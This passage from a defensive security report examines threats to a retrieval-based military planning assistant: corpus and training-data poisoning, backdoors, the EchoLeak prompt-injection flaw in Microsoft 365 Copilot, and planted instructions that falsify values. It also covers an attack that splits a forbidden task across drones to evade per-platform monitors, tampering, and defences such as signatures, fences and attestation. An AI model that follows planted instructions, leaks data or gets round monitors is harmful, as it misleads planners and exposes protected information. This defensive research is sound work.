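and flags any rule with a spread below 0.17. A rule with distances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.34 has a spread of 0.29 and passes, while one with distances of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.29 has a spread of 0.08 and fails. The search fetches ten candidates, discards those that either check flags and gives the model the best three that remain.

The defence flagged all 24 poisoned rules and no genuine ones, and kept poisoned rules out of the context at every poisoning level. It added about 7 milliseconds per mission. Two common alternatives found 13 of the 24, and two more found none.

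These results are weaker than they look, because the researchers fitted the boundary to the same 60 genuine rules that they used to count false alarms. They also set the 0.17 threshold after seeing the gap between the genuine and poisoned scores. As published, the distance formula doesn't exclude a genuine rule from its own category, so the rule's nearest neighbour there is itself, at distance zero. This widens its spread, an advantage that a new genuine rule would not have. In the comparison with other detectors, the support vector machine alone raised one false alarm, but the full system, which flags a rule when either check does, raised none. It should have raised at least one, so the two tests probably used different settings.

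The paper acknowledges that the defence depends on the three categories and that the experiment covered one simulated scenario. It leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. Such an attacker could, for example, write a false rule that stays within one category, so that only the boundary check could catch it.

At the example headquarters, the system could also flag genuine orders. An operation order legitimately mixes tasks, rules of engagement and equipment, so its passages could resemble the poisoned rules. The system permanently removes whatever it flags without asking an operator, so a false alarm could delete part of the order that everyone is supposed to follow.

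A small, stable set of rules can be protected more simply than with a statistical detector. The judge scored the experiment by comparing each rule in the context with a clean copy of the knowledge base, and anyone who has such a copy can block every added rule the same way. A headquarters could do this for its standing procedures, but not for intelligence summaries and engineers' reports that arrive every day.

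Other defences based on text have also done poorly. Zou and colleagues reworded each question before the search, and the attack still succeeded in 79–93% of cases. Removing duplicate texts had no effect because the false texts all differed. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five still left the attack's success rate above 40% on one question set. Such defences struggle because a forged report of a 25-tonne limit can contain exactly the words an honest engineer would write about a weak bridge.

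### Poisoned training data

Staff can delete a false document from the index once they find it, but they cannot delete it from a model that was trained on it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

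Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would become impractical as training sets grew. The new result undermines that assumption, at least up to 13 billion parameters. But the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which a planner would notice at once. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Neither experiment planted a specific false fact, so the 250-document figure is not evidence that an attacker could make a model misstate the Orla bridge's limit. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean data.

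Poisoning the training data and poisoning the corpus suit different attackers. Someone who poisons public training text must do so before the supplier collects it, perhaps years before the operation, and must later get the trigger into a prompt on the SECRET network. Someone who poisons the corpus can respond to this week's plan and needs no trigger beyond an ordinary question about a bridge. The network boundary does not stop a backdoor, because the backdoor arrives inside the approved model. Corpus poisoning is also easier to investigate, since the audit log shows which passages the search retrieved but would not link an answer to a document in the training data.

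### Signatures on stored entries

The wording of a document is poor evidence that it can be trusted, so a system can check where the document came from instead. Sharma (2026) tested this in *SMSR* on a simulated company assistant that keeps notes from earlier sessions and searches them much as a planning assistant searches its corpus. The attacker added false notes on 15 matters of company policy, such as the largest expense allowed without the finance chief's approval. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 93–100% of cases, even though the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was much newer than those in PoisonedRAG. A more capable model has no special advantage here, because it can learn a private company's expense limit, or a bridge's load limit, only from the documents.

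Sharma's defence uses a server to sign each note that arrives by the approved route with a secret key, and the search excludes any note without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of unsigned notes to zero, even for notes written to get past content filters. But the server also signed false notes from a legitimate user, and these still succeeded in 93–100% of cases.

At the headquarters, signing would stop an intruder who writes forged passages directly into the index without access to the signing key, but not the allied clerk or the aggrieved planner, whose reports go through the normal import process. Documents from the compromised upstream feed in the mission experiment could also get through if the import software signed whatever the feed delivered.

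### Sampling and majority votes

Sharma added a defence against false notes with valid signatures. The software retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random and asks the model for an answer. It does this five times and keeps the answer that most runs support. If one of the 20 entries is false, a draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 0.25. The attacker needs at least three of the five draws, so even if the model always believes the false entry, the chance of success is at most

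10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104

In 450 trials, the measured rate was 8.0%.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. If two of the 20 entries are false, the same number as in the bridge example, a draw contains at least one of them about 45% of the time, and the upper limit rises to 40%. With three false entries, the limit is 68%. Sharma tested neither case, but the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time in a smaller store where three of 13 entries were false.

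The result also depends on how the software counts votes. Runs without the false entry tended to word their answers differently, while runs with it repeated the same false figure. The false answer won in 93.3% of cases when the software counted identical strings of text, but in 13.3% of cases on the same runs when a judge model labelled each answer correct, malicious or neither. That comparison covered only 15 questions. It also relied on the judge recognising malicious answers, and every test question came with a known right answer and a known false one. Nobody at the headquarters can give the judge the bridge's true limit in advance. The software could group answers by the tonnage they give, but the largest group might still be wrong.

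Sampling can lose true information as well. If only one genuine passage among the 20 gives the 40-tonne limit, it too appears in a quarter of the draws, so the majority answer will usually be that the passages don't contain enough information. That answer is better than a false limit, but the planner will still have to look up the bridge by hand. In Sharma's tests, the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%.

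A competing method, A-MemGuard, kept the attack's success rate to 3.8% in the same study. It compares the model's answer using the stored notes with its answer from general knowledge, and uses the general-knowledge answer when they differ. This worked because the model had no independent knowledge of the company's policies, so the two answers always differed and the method always discarded the one based on the notes. That would make it unsuitable for a planning assistant, because planners need answers that come from the documents.

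### Corroboration and enemy deception

Another approach is to require agreement between sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system for assistants that can take actions such as making payments. The system labels each stored item with its origin when it arrives. Information from an untrusted source can determine a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact payment.

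The labels have to survive what Louck calls laundering, in which untrusted information loses its link to its source. This can happen when the assistant summarises the information, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when an attacker plants several items that appear to agree. In tests on eight models, laundering succeeded against existing defences in up to 68% of cases and never against Louck's. His guarantee depends on the labels being correct at the start, and it covers only actions. A false item can still influence an ordinary answer, a risk he describes as "mitigated, not eliminated". Since the example assistant only answers and drafts, the headquarters would have to extend the rule to cover that output, for instance by requiring two independent sources before a bridge limit enters a draft plan.

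A false claim would be easy to launder at the headquarters, because the assistant's own drafts can return to the corpus under a planner's name. If a draft repeats the forged 25-tonne limit, the next search finds both the forged report and a colleague's document that seems to confirm it. To prevent this, the system must record the original source in every summary and draft, and count the two documents as one source.

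It is harder to judge whether reports are independent when the enemy deceives an honest reporter. Suppose the enemy wants the fuel convoy to take the coastal road and spreads a false rumour that floods have cracked the Orla bridge's piers. Local officials believe it, and an allied reconnaissance officer accurately reports their statement that the bridge can now carry only 25 tonnes. The signature correctly identifies the officer as the author, and nobody has altered the report.

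If the piers really were cracked, the officials would tell the officer the same thing, the officer would write the same report, and the same key would sign it. Sharma's scheme computes the signature from the content, the session, the time and the key. All four can be identical whether the bridge is weak or sound, so the check gives the same result. A longer key or a better algorithm would not help, because the condition of the bridge is not one of the inputs.

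Choosing the limit that appears in the most documents could increase the error's influence. An intelligence summary quotes the officer's report, and a logistics clerk updates the route table to match. The corpus now holds three signed documents with the 25-tonne limit and one older engineers' report with the 40-tonne limit. A majority vote would select the rumoured 25-tonne limit, although all three documents depend on a single conversation with local officials.

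The headquarters therefore needs to record who observed something and how, separately from who wrote and signed the document. Here, that record would show that one second-hand statement conflicts with one engineering survey, and a planner could ask for a new inspection. Aerial photographs might provide independent evidence, unless the enemy has also faked visible damage. Until the inspection, the assistant should report both limits with their original sources and not choose between them.

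## Injection: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A document can mislead the assistant with an instruction as well as with a false claim, as a forged report does. If the model follows the instruction, its answer can be wrong even when every fact in the corpus is true. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's email, files and chats. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft's advisory lists it as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10.

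### How one email could expose internal files

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, even if the employee had not opened it or clicked on anything. Copilot searched incoming mail together with internal documents, so the model received a stranger's text alongside confidential files. The model followed an instruction in the email to put information from those files in a web address inside its answer. The employee's browser automatically contacted that address to display an image, and the request sent the information outside the organization.

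Five boundaries could have prevented this, and all of them failed.

| Boundary | What went wrong in Copilot | Counterpart at the example headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Outside and inside sources | A stranger's email entered the same searchable collection as internal files | An allied annex enters the same corpus as American orders |
| Injection filter | Microsoft's classifier did not recognise the email as an attack | Any filter on imported documents |
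| Instructions and data | The model followed text that the search had retrieved | The planning assistant's own model |
| Links in answers | Copilot removed some external links but missed others | The screen that displays answers |
| Browser restrictions | The list of permitted addresses included services that could pass a request on to the attacker | Internal servers that the display may contact |

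Copilot's access permissions worked as intended, since it retrieved only files the employee was allowed to read. But a stranger's text could direct what the model did with those files, which Aim Labs called an "LLM scope violation".

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported that none had been affected. Its advisory does not explain which boundaries the company repaired. Better handling of links would have stopped the theft, but it would not have made the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

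### One sequence of tokens

Microsoft could repair the link handling and the browser restrictions like any other software. The model's failure to separate instructions from data is harder to repair. The model processes the assembled prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, trace injection to the attention calculation, which sets how strongly each token influences another. For tokens i and j, the attention score is

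aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens and d is the length of each list. The formula has no term for whether token j came from the headquarters' standing instructions or from an allied annex. Engineers can put markers around the annex, but the markers are tokens too, and they help only if the model has learned to respect them.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command from whatever a visitor types, and an attacker types text that the database then executes. Developers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. According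 to the NCSC, language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed, so designers should limit the damage that a misled model can do. The NCSC suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Separating instructions from data is even harder with military documents, because an operation order consists largely of instructions and amendments legitimately contain directions to replace one figure with another. The assistant has to report these instructions to the planner without following them.

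### What an instruction could do on the isolated network

The last step of EchoLeak needs an outbound route, which the isolated network lacks. The headquarters should still display answers as plain text. If the display loaded images automatically, an intruder who controlled an internal server could collect information there in much the same way.

Other harms need no outbound connection. A planted instruction can make the assistant leave the drones out of an answer. It can also change a draft order so that the movement paragraph sends the convoy along the coastal road, even though the bridge route appears in every source the paragraph cites.

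A planted instruction can also move text into a document that more people are allowed to read. Suppose a planner asks for a convoy summary to share with allied logistics staff, and the instruction makes the model include timings from an American-only table. The planner releases the summary in good faith. If the attacker works in the allied ministry, they can then get the timings from the summary, a reply that isolation was supposed to prevent.

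### Planted instructions in technical documents

The closest measurements for such documents come from industry. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested how planted instructions affect models that turn technical documents into structured records. The six tasks included writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, and inspection reports from inspectors' notes. A planning assistant does similar work with an engineers' survey.

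The researchers tried to make the model override its task, omit information, falsify a value, break the required format or reveal something confidential, using an instruction either hidden in the source document or added to the end of the prompt. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%), with a rate of 57.0% for instructions hidden in the document and 73.2% for those added to the prompt. The lower rate fits an allied clerk, who can only write documents, while the higher rate fits an intruder who can alter the assembled prompt.

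The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | All planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so it is unclear which version produced the last result. The other four models are old or small, so their rates are weak evidence about the newest models.

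Even Claude Sonnet, which followed 5% of instructions to omit something, followed 45% of instructions to falsify a value. GPT-4o followed every instruction to falsify. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction resembles a correction, which a model often has good reason to accept. This is a serious problem for a planning assistant, because it receives genuine corrections to load limits and timings every day.

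Omission succeeded in 27% of maintenance trials and 78% of inspection trials, so a headquarters cannot assume that a low rate on one kind of document applies to another.

Claude sometimes reported the attack to the user. In a procurement task, it noted an attempt to change a price to $0.01 and gave the real figure of $11,040. In another case, it warned about a confidential section but repeated the section's reference number in the warning. An assistant can therefore leak a suspicious passage by quoting it in an explanation.

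Each model generated one synthetic document per task from a template, and the researchers then reviewed and edited the documents. The experiment tested no defences. The researchers scored outputs by searching for tell-tale text, so an output could count as a successful attack even if the model quoted the planted value only to reject it. The design as described, with three versions of each instruction, would give 4,500 trials, but the paper reports 3,000 without explaining the difference. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

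### A planted note that changes tasking

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, July 2026) studies an injection that changes what units do. The paper simulates three drones and a ground vehicle on a surveillance mission. A language model on each platform turns the commander's intent into tasks, and conventional software handles navigation and safety. The mission order forbids the group from building or transmitting a complete intelligence profile of a protected facility without approval.

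An adversary plants an intelligence note containing an instruction to divide the forbidden collection among the platforms, and one drone retrieves it. One platform then records coordinates, another takes images, another identifies communications equipment, and the ground vehicle maps access routes. Each task is permissible on its own, but together they produce the forbidden profile.

Each platform had a monitor that checked its own actions, and a mission-level monitor checked the group's. The attack caused three violations: the complete profile, radio transmissions above the group's limit, and unauthorised entry into a sensitive zone. The platform monitors detected none of them because each checked only one platform, while the mission monitor detected all three when communications worked. In one version of the test, for example, four platforms each sent 300 bytes, below their individual limit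 of 500, but the total of 1,200 exceeded the group limit of 900.

Kekatos and colleagues then deleted one report and, in a separate test, jammed one platform. An ordinary central monitor missed three violations across those tests and reported that all was well. Their own system detected the missing reports and returned "unknown". A planning assistant could follow the same rule. If the search finds no current intelligence summary for the eastern bank, the answer should include that fact, because leaving it out would look like an absence of threats.

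These results show that the monitor's logic works, but they do not establish a detection rate for real missions. The monitor detects only violations of rules written in advance, and the study assumes that platforms report their own actions honestly. Real language models produced the split, but the paper gives no success rates for the attack. It summarises a separate study of seven models, in which weaker open models complied. The strongest refused the obvious version but complied when the request was reworded or broken into harmless-looking pieces.

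The example assistant only drafts orders, so a person would have to issue each task. But if it drafts separate orders for four units, each unit's staff may see only its own task, which may seem reasonable by itself. The headquarters should check the drafts together against the restrictions on the whole operation.

### Filters and markers

A filter checks retrieved text and removes or flags anything that looks like an attack. Markers leave the text in place but label it as data. Zhang and colleagues compared both with other defences on Llama 3 8B, using four sets of test attacks. The first set, SEP, resembles the data they used to train their own model.

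| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Task repeated after the untrusted text | 25.5% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 28.0% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| PromptLocate, a filter | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| SecAlign, training to resist injection | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
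| Zhang and colleagues' model | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The filter rows give the share of attacks the filter missed, while the other rows give the share that succeeded. PromptGuard's 53.8% therefore does not mean that it made the model more vulnerable, since the model might have ignored many of the attacks the filter missed. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which would matter at the headquarters because a filter trained to find commands might flag the operation order.

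Fixed test sets flatter a defence. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their text to the defence they face, have defeated many published filters.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) analyses markers mathematically, assuming the worst possible model, one whose responses to planted text the attacker can choose. If the marking process is reversible, such a model can respond to marked text exactly as it would to the original, so marking provides no guarantee. Real models are usually better, as the table shows, and markers are easy enough to add that they are worth using. But the protection comes from the model's training, so it can change when the model changes.

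### Models that track the origin of text

Zhang and colleagues tried to give the model the distinction that the NCSC found missing. Their software labels every token by origin: the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's request and other trusted text, or untrusted outside text. The attention score then becomes

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the origins of the two tokens. B starts as a large negative number when the model's output or the user's text attends to untrusted text, and as zero for other pairs. Training then adjusts it.

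As an illustration, suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 3, and the last is untrusted. The model converts scores into shares of attention by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the untrusted token gets

e³ / (e² + e¹ + e³) ≈ 67%

If B lowers its score by 10, the share falls below 0.01%. The attack's wording makes little difference because the origin label does not depend on it.

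Attackers with full knowledge of the model still had little success. One automated attack succeeded in 50.7% of cases against the unprotected model and 1.4% against the new one. The success rate of a different attack fell from about 48% to under 2%, although the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for it. When the researchers set B to zero in the trained model, attack success rates on the four test sets rose to 68–90%, so B accounts for most of the protection.

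The method suppresses legitimate text labelled untrusted as strongly as it suppresses an attack, which the paper acknowledges and which is a serious drawback for a planning assistant. If the headquarters labels the allied engineers' report untrusted, the model may be unable to use the 40-tonne limit, but if it labels the report trusted, the model treats any instruction planted in it as trusted too. A parameterised query avoids this choice because the database can use the visitor's text in full without executing it.

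The training examples avoided the dilemma because the researchers labelled only the planted instruction as untrusted and left the document around it trusted. A real import system could label the whole report as coming from an ally, but could not identify the malicious sentence. On 805 general requests, the protected Llama model was about as useful as the original, but the researchers did not test whether it could answer from documents labelled untrusted.

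The method also requires changing the model's internal calculations and training it further. The researchers did this on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. A headquarters without access to a commercial model's weights would need the supplier to do both.

### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

Another approach is to assume that the model may follow a planted instruction and to use ordinary software to limit the consequences. The simplest version is a fence, where the software withdraws any tool that could send information out after the model has read untrusted text.

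Dongol analyses fences for assistants that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. The analysis compares the real assistant with an imaginary reference that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys planted instructions. Let V(c, s) be what the attacker sees after sending content c when the secret is s. The real assistant leaks the difference between two secrets s₁ and s₂ if, for some c,

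V_real(c, s₁) ≠ V_real(c, s₂)

It counts as relatively secure if, for every such pair, the attacker could also have told the secrets apart through the reference, perhaps with different content c′:

V_reference(c′, s₁) ≠ V_reference(c′, s₂)

This allows disclosures that are part of the assistant's job. If the headquarters has approved an assistant that sends convoy dates to any ally who requests them, an injection that obtains the same dates leaks nothing new.

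The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose the assistant's job is only to tell an ally whether a proposed date clashes with the convoy, and an injection makes it send the actual date. An ally could have distinguished any two possible dates by proposing one of them, so the definition allows the disclosure. A stricter version, in which the reference's input cannot depend on the secret, rules it out.

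Dongol proves that a fence meets even the stricter version for every plan if the software withdraws the relevant tools at the first untrusted read and never restores them. The proof also requires that each obeyed instruction makes only one tool call and that the secrets don't affect when instructions are obeyed. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results, so a mistake is more likely to lie in how well the definitions match a real system than in the proofs.

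The analysis also gives verdicts on 25 small example assistants, and several of them suggest rules for the headquarters:

- **Withdraw the export function before the search runs.** A fence that closes after the model reads the annex leaves a gap in which an instruction can act.
- **Restore it only in a new session.** If the old annex is still in the conversation, its instruction can wait until the function returns.
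- **Approve the exact text.** If a planner approves just "one export to the coalition portal", an injected export can use up the approval and send something else. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little.

The example assistant reads outside documents for almost every question, and a strict fence would prevent it from exporting anything after that. A planner could still copy an approved draft by hand.

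CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, is more flexible. One model writes the plan from the user's request and never sees untrusted text. A separate model reads that text but has no tools and can only return answers. Software tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before any tool call. If a coalition summary draws on a table releasable only to the United States and a report releasable to the United States and two allies, its permitted readers are

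{US} ∩ {US, A, B} = {US}

The software would then block release to the allies, whatever the model had written.

In Dongol's simplified version, tags of this kind stopped every leak the attacker could cause, but they also blocked the honest reply because it drew on private notes too. At the headquarters, an officer with release authority would have to review many legitimate summaries. Tags can also miss information that passes through a choice. If private notes influence whether the assistant sends "yes" or "no", the message reveals something about them even though both words are public. CaMeL has a stricter mode for this problem, but the analysis does not test it.

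### Corrupted answers and other exclusions

The proofs cover leaks but not hijacking, in which an instruction makes the assistant do something harmful without revealing a secret. In a CaMeL-style design, a planted instruction cannot make the reading model call a tool, but it can still make that model return a wrong answer, which the rest of the system uses. For example, a false limit of 25 tonnes or a threat list that falsely reads "none" may pass every tag check.

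This is the most important exclusion for the example headquarters because the assistant's main product is its answers. Isolation already makes leaks difficult, and the assistant has few tools for a fence to withdraw.

The analysis also leaves out assistants whose model chooses each action as it goes, and tools whose replies depend on the request, so it doesn't cover an assistant that writes its own search queries. It assumes that a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text. That assumption would fail at the headquarters if an assistant's draft returned to the corpus with a planted instruction still in it and the import software labelled the draft as a trusted colleague's work.

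The headquarters could at least limit how far a corrupted answer spreads by running the model separately on each document and accepting only a few fixed fields, such as load limit, vehicle weight and reported threats. Ordinary software would then compare 36 tonnes with 40 and list every reported threat. An instruction in the allied annex could still falsify the fields taken from the annex, but it could not remove the drone reports in the intelligence summary, because the model would read the summary without the annex.

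This design would suit routine questions about bridges and fuel better than open-ended drafting, where the model has to weigh several documents together. It would also fail if the annex were the only document to mention the drones. The model could return an empty threat list for the annex, and the software would have no other information about the drones to put in the answer.

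## Tampering: swapped models, altered prompts and changed tools

Tampering changes the assistant that the headquarters approved, whereas poisoning and injection work through documents and leave it unchanged. Someone with access to the server could, for example, load a different model or add a line favouring the coastal road to the standing instructions. The usual defence is to compare each part with its approved version before the assistant runs. An experiment from November 2026 measured how much this helps.

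### Comparing parts with approved versions

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight university-like organisations, each with five AI agents that handle admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside requests. Before an agent answers a request, software outside the language models checks who sent it and whether a recognised organisation vouches for the sender. The software then compares the agent's model, web-search tool and system prompt (its standing instructions) with their approved versions.

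The security tests used two of the organisations and 14 attacks. The researchers planned 75 trials of each attack, running each of five wordings three times on each of five older or small models. A panel of five judge models decided by majority vote whether the system had stopped the attack. Four of the judges were also among the models being tested, so those models helped judge their own outputs.

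| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with sender checks only | Stopped after adding the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Replace the search tool | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| Alter the system prompt | 27% | Not measured | 100% |

Without the comparison, an attack failed only if the model refused to comply. The replacement search tool returned false content and an instruction to leak data, and most models refused to follow that instruction. They refused the altered system prompt much less often, perhaps because it arrived as their own instructions. When the researchers replaced the model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it did the job it was given, and the request contained nothing for it to refuse.

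With the comparison switched on, ordinary code stops the request before the model runs if any of the three parts differs from the approved version, so the attack's wording and the choice of model no longer matter. The design almost guarantees the 100% results, because each attack changed something that the code compares. The 0% result is more informative, because it suggests that a headquarters cannot rely on the assistant's behaviour to reveal a swapped model. The 19-point gain for tools is less certain than the other two gains, because the rates for attacks that no check targeted drifted by 10 to 25 points between runs.

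The checks had little effect on normal work. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without them and 92% with them, and all the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request.

The experiment leaves out much of what an intruder could do. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that someone who controlled the host computer could have falsified the result, because the comparison ran in the same process as the agents and used no signed evidence. They did not check the operating system or other software underneath. The code identified the search tool by its module and function name, so it would probably miss an edit inside the approved function. It also checked only the first agent a request reached. The checks did not cover instructions hidden in data, and the system stopped about half of those attacks with or without the checks.

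### What an intruder could change at the headquarters

None of the 14 attacks altered a search index, an embedding model or permission labels, on which the planning assistant depends.

| Part | Possible change | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A weaker or altered model | The file differs from the approved one, but answers may look normal |
| Embedding model | A version that ranks the engineers' report too low | The file differs, and fixed test questions retrieve different passages |
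| Index | A bridge limit of 60 tonnes in place of 40, or a missing passage | The index no longer matches the stored documents |
| Permission labels | Access to the deception plan for logistics staff | The label differs from the document's marking, but the people who gain access may not report it |
| Standing instructions | A line that favours the coastal road | The text differs from the approved version, and many answers lean the same way |
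| Tools | A citation viewer that displays altered text | The code differs, and the original document reads differently when opened another way |
| Updates | A malicious update, or a missing security fix | Testing may reveal a malicious update, and the version number reveals a missing fix |
| Logs | Edited or deleted entries | Edits break a chain of hashes, but deletions at the end may not show |

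The log in the experiment illustrates the last row. Each signed entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter but still valid chain, and the test did not detect this. An insider could therefore delete the last ten minutes unnoticed unless another system regularly records the log's length.

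Testing the assistant's answers is a weaker way to find a swapped model than inspecting its files, so a headquarters that can inspect the files should do that first. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the answers followed a different statistical pattern from those of the weights Meta had released. These differences don't necessarily show bad intent, since a provider might compress a model to save money. The audit's test had a median detection rate of about 77% across various distortions, and it needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. *AEX* (2026) adds that a service can pass tests of a model's identity and still behave differently.

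### Hashes, signatures and signed inventories

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. When staff approve a weights file W, they record

h = SHA-256(W)

Before loading a weights file W′, the server computes SHA-256(W′) and continues only if the result equals the recorded hash h. Changing one digit in a file of several hundred gigabytes gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an intruder who can replace the weights may be able to replace h too.

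A digital signature lets the server detect an intruder who alters a file and replaces its hash to match. The approving officer signs the original hash with a private key, and the server verifies the signature with the matching public key. The intruder cannot sign the new hash without the private key. They could, however, reinstall an older version with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid.

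A signed inventory deals with old versions by listing every approved part with its hash, current version and origin. In the scheme proposed by *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), the server checks three things before it loads a model:

- The file's hash matches the signed one.
- The signature is valid and appears in a log to which entries can only be added.
- The model's recorded history satisfies local policy, for instance on approved training data.

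*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar gate for datasets, add-on software and models, but only outlines how to evaluate it.

At the headquarters, the inventory should cover the embedding model, conversion software, access-filter rules and standing instructions as well as the language model. The index is harder to include because it changes with every import. The import software could sign a new hash of the index each time. This would expose an edit made directly in the database, but not a forged report imported in the normal way.

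### Trusted execution and attestation

All these checks depend on the computer that performs them. An intruder who controls the operating system can make it report a match whatever the file contains. A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from its administrators. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that neither the operating system nor the administrators ever hold. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

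Attestation lets another computer check what is running inside. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how the processor and GPU take part. For the planning assistant, it would work as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
2. The processor signs the result with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The GPU produces its own signed report.
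3. A separate computer at the headquarters verifies both signatures and compares the results with the signed inventory.
4. If everything matches, that computer releases the keys that decrypt the model weights and the index.

The software in step 1 must include the program that checks the weights. Otherwise, attestation would confirm the operating system but not the model. The headquarters must also protect each server the assistant uses, since the index may be on a different server from the model. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) warns that protecting one component does not automatically protect the storage, tools and connections around it.

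This arrangement lets the headquarters use a cloud provider's hardware without trusting the provider's administrators, but the headquarters still has to trust the chip manufacturers. It also cannot switch the protection on alone. Every hardware or cryptographic defence against the provider that Zhou and colleagues reviewed required the provider's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer attested answers through their model interfaces, although the underlying hardware was already in production. Services on classified clouds may differ, so a headquarters should settle in its contract whether the provider will supply attested answers.

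### What confidential computing costs

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant figure for the assistant's search, finding that retrieval was 6–7% slower in confidential mode with Intel TDX. The paper tested keyword search, keyword search with a reranker, and embedding search on BEIR, a public collection of search benchmarks, with the documents in an Elasticsearch database. All the tests ran on ordinary processors. BEIR has no clearance or nationality tags, so the figure excludes the time needed to filter by them. Intel partly funded the work.

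For generating answers, the published costs vary widely.

| Study | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor | Up to about 10% less output per second |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100 GPU | 4–8% less output per second |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) | One NVIDIA H100 GPU | 15–17% less output per second, first word 22–28% later |
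| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200 GPUs, tuned software | 1–3% less output per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200 GPUs, standard software | 30–40% less output per second in the worst cases |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, but they divide by the slower, confidential result. For the first model, output fell from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens per second, so the loss relative to normal operation is

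(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) / 1,458.65 ≈ 15.0%

The same calculation gives 17.5% for the second. A planner who normally waits two seconds for the first word would wait about two and a half.

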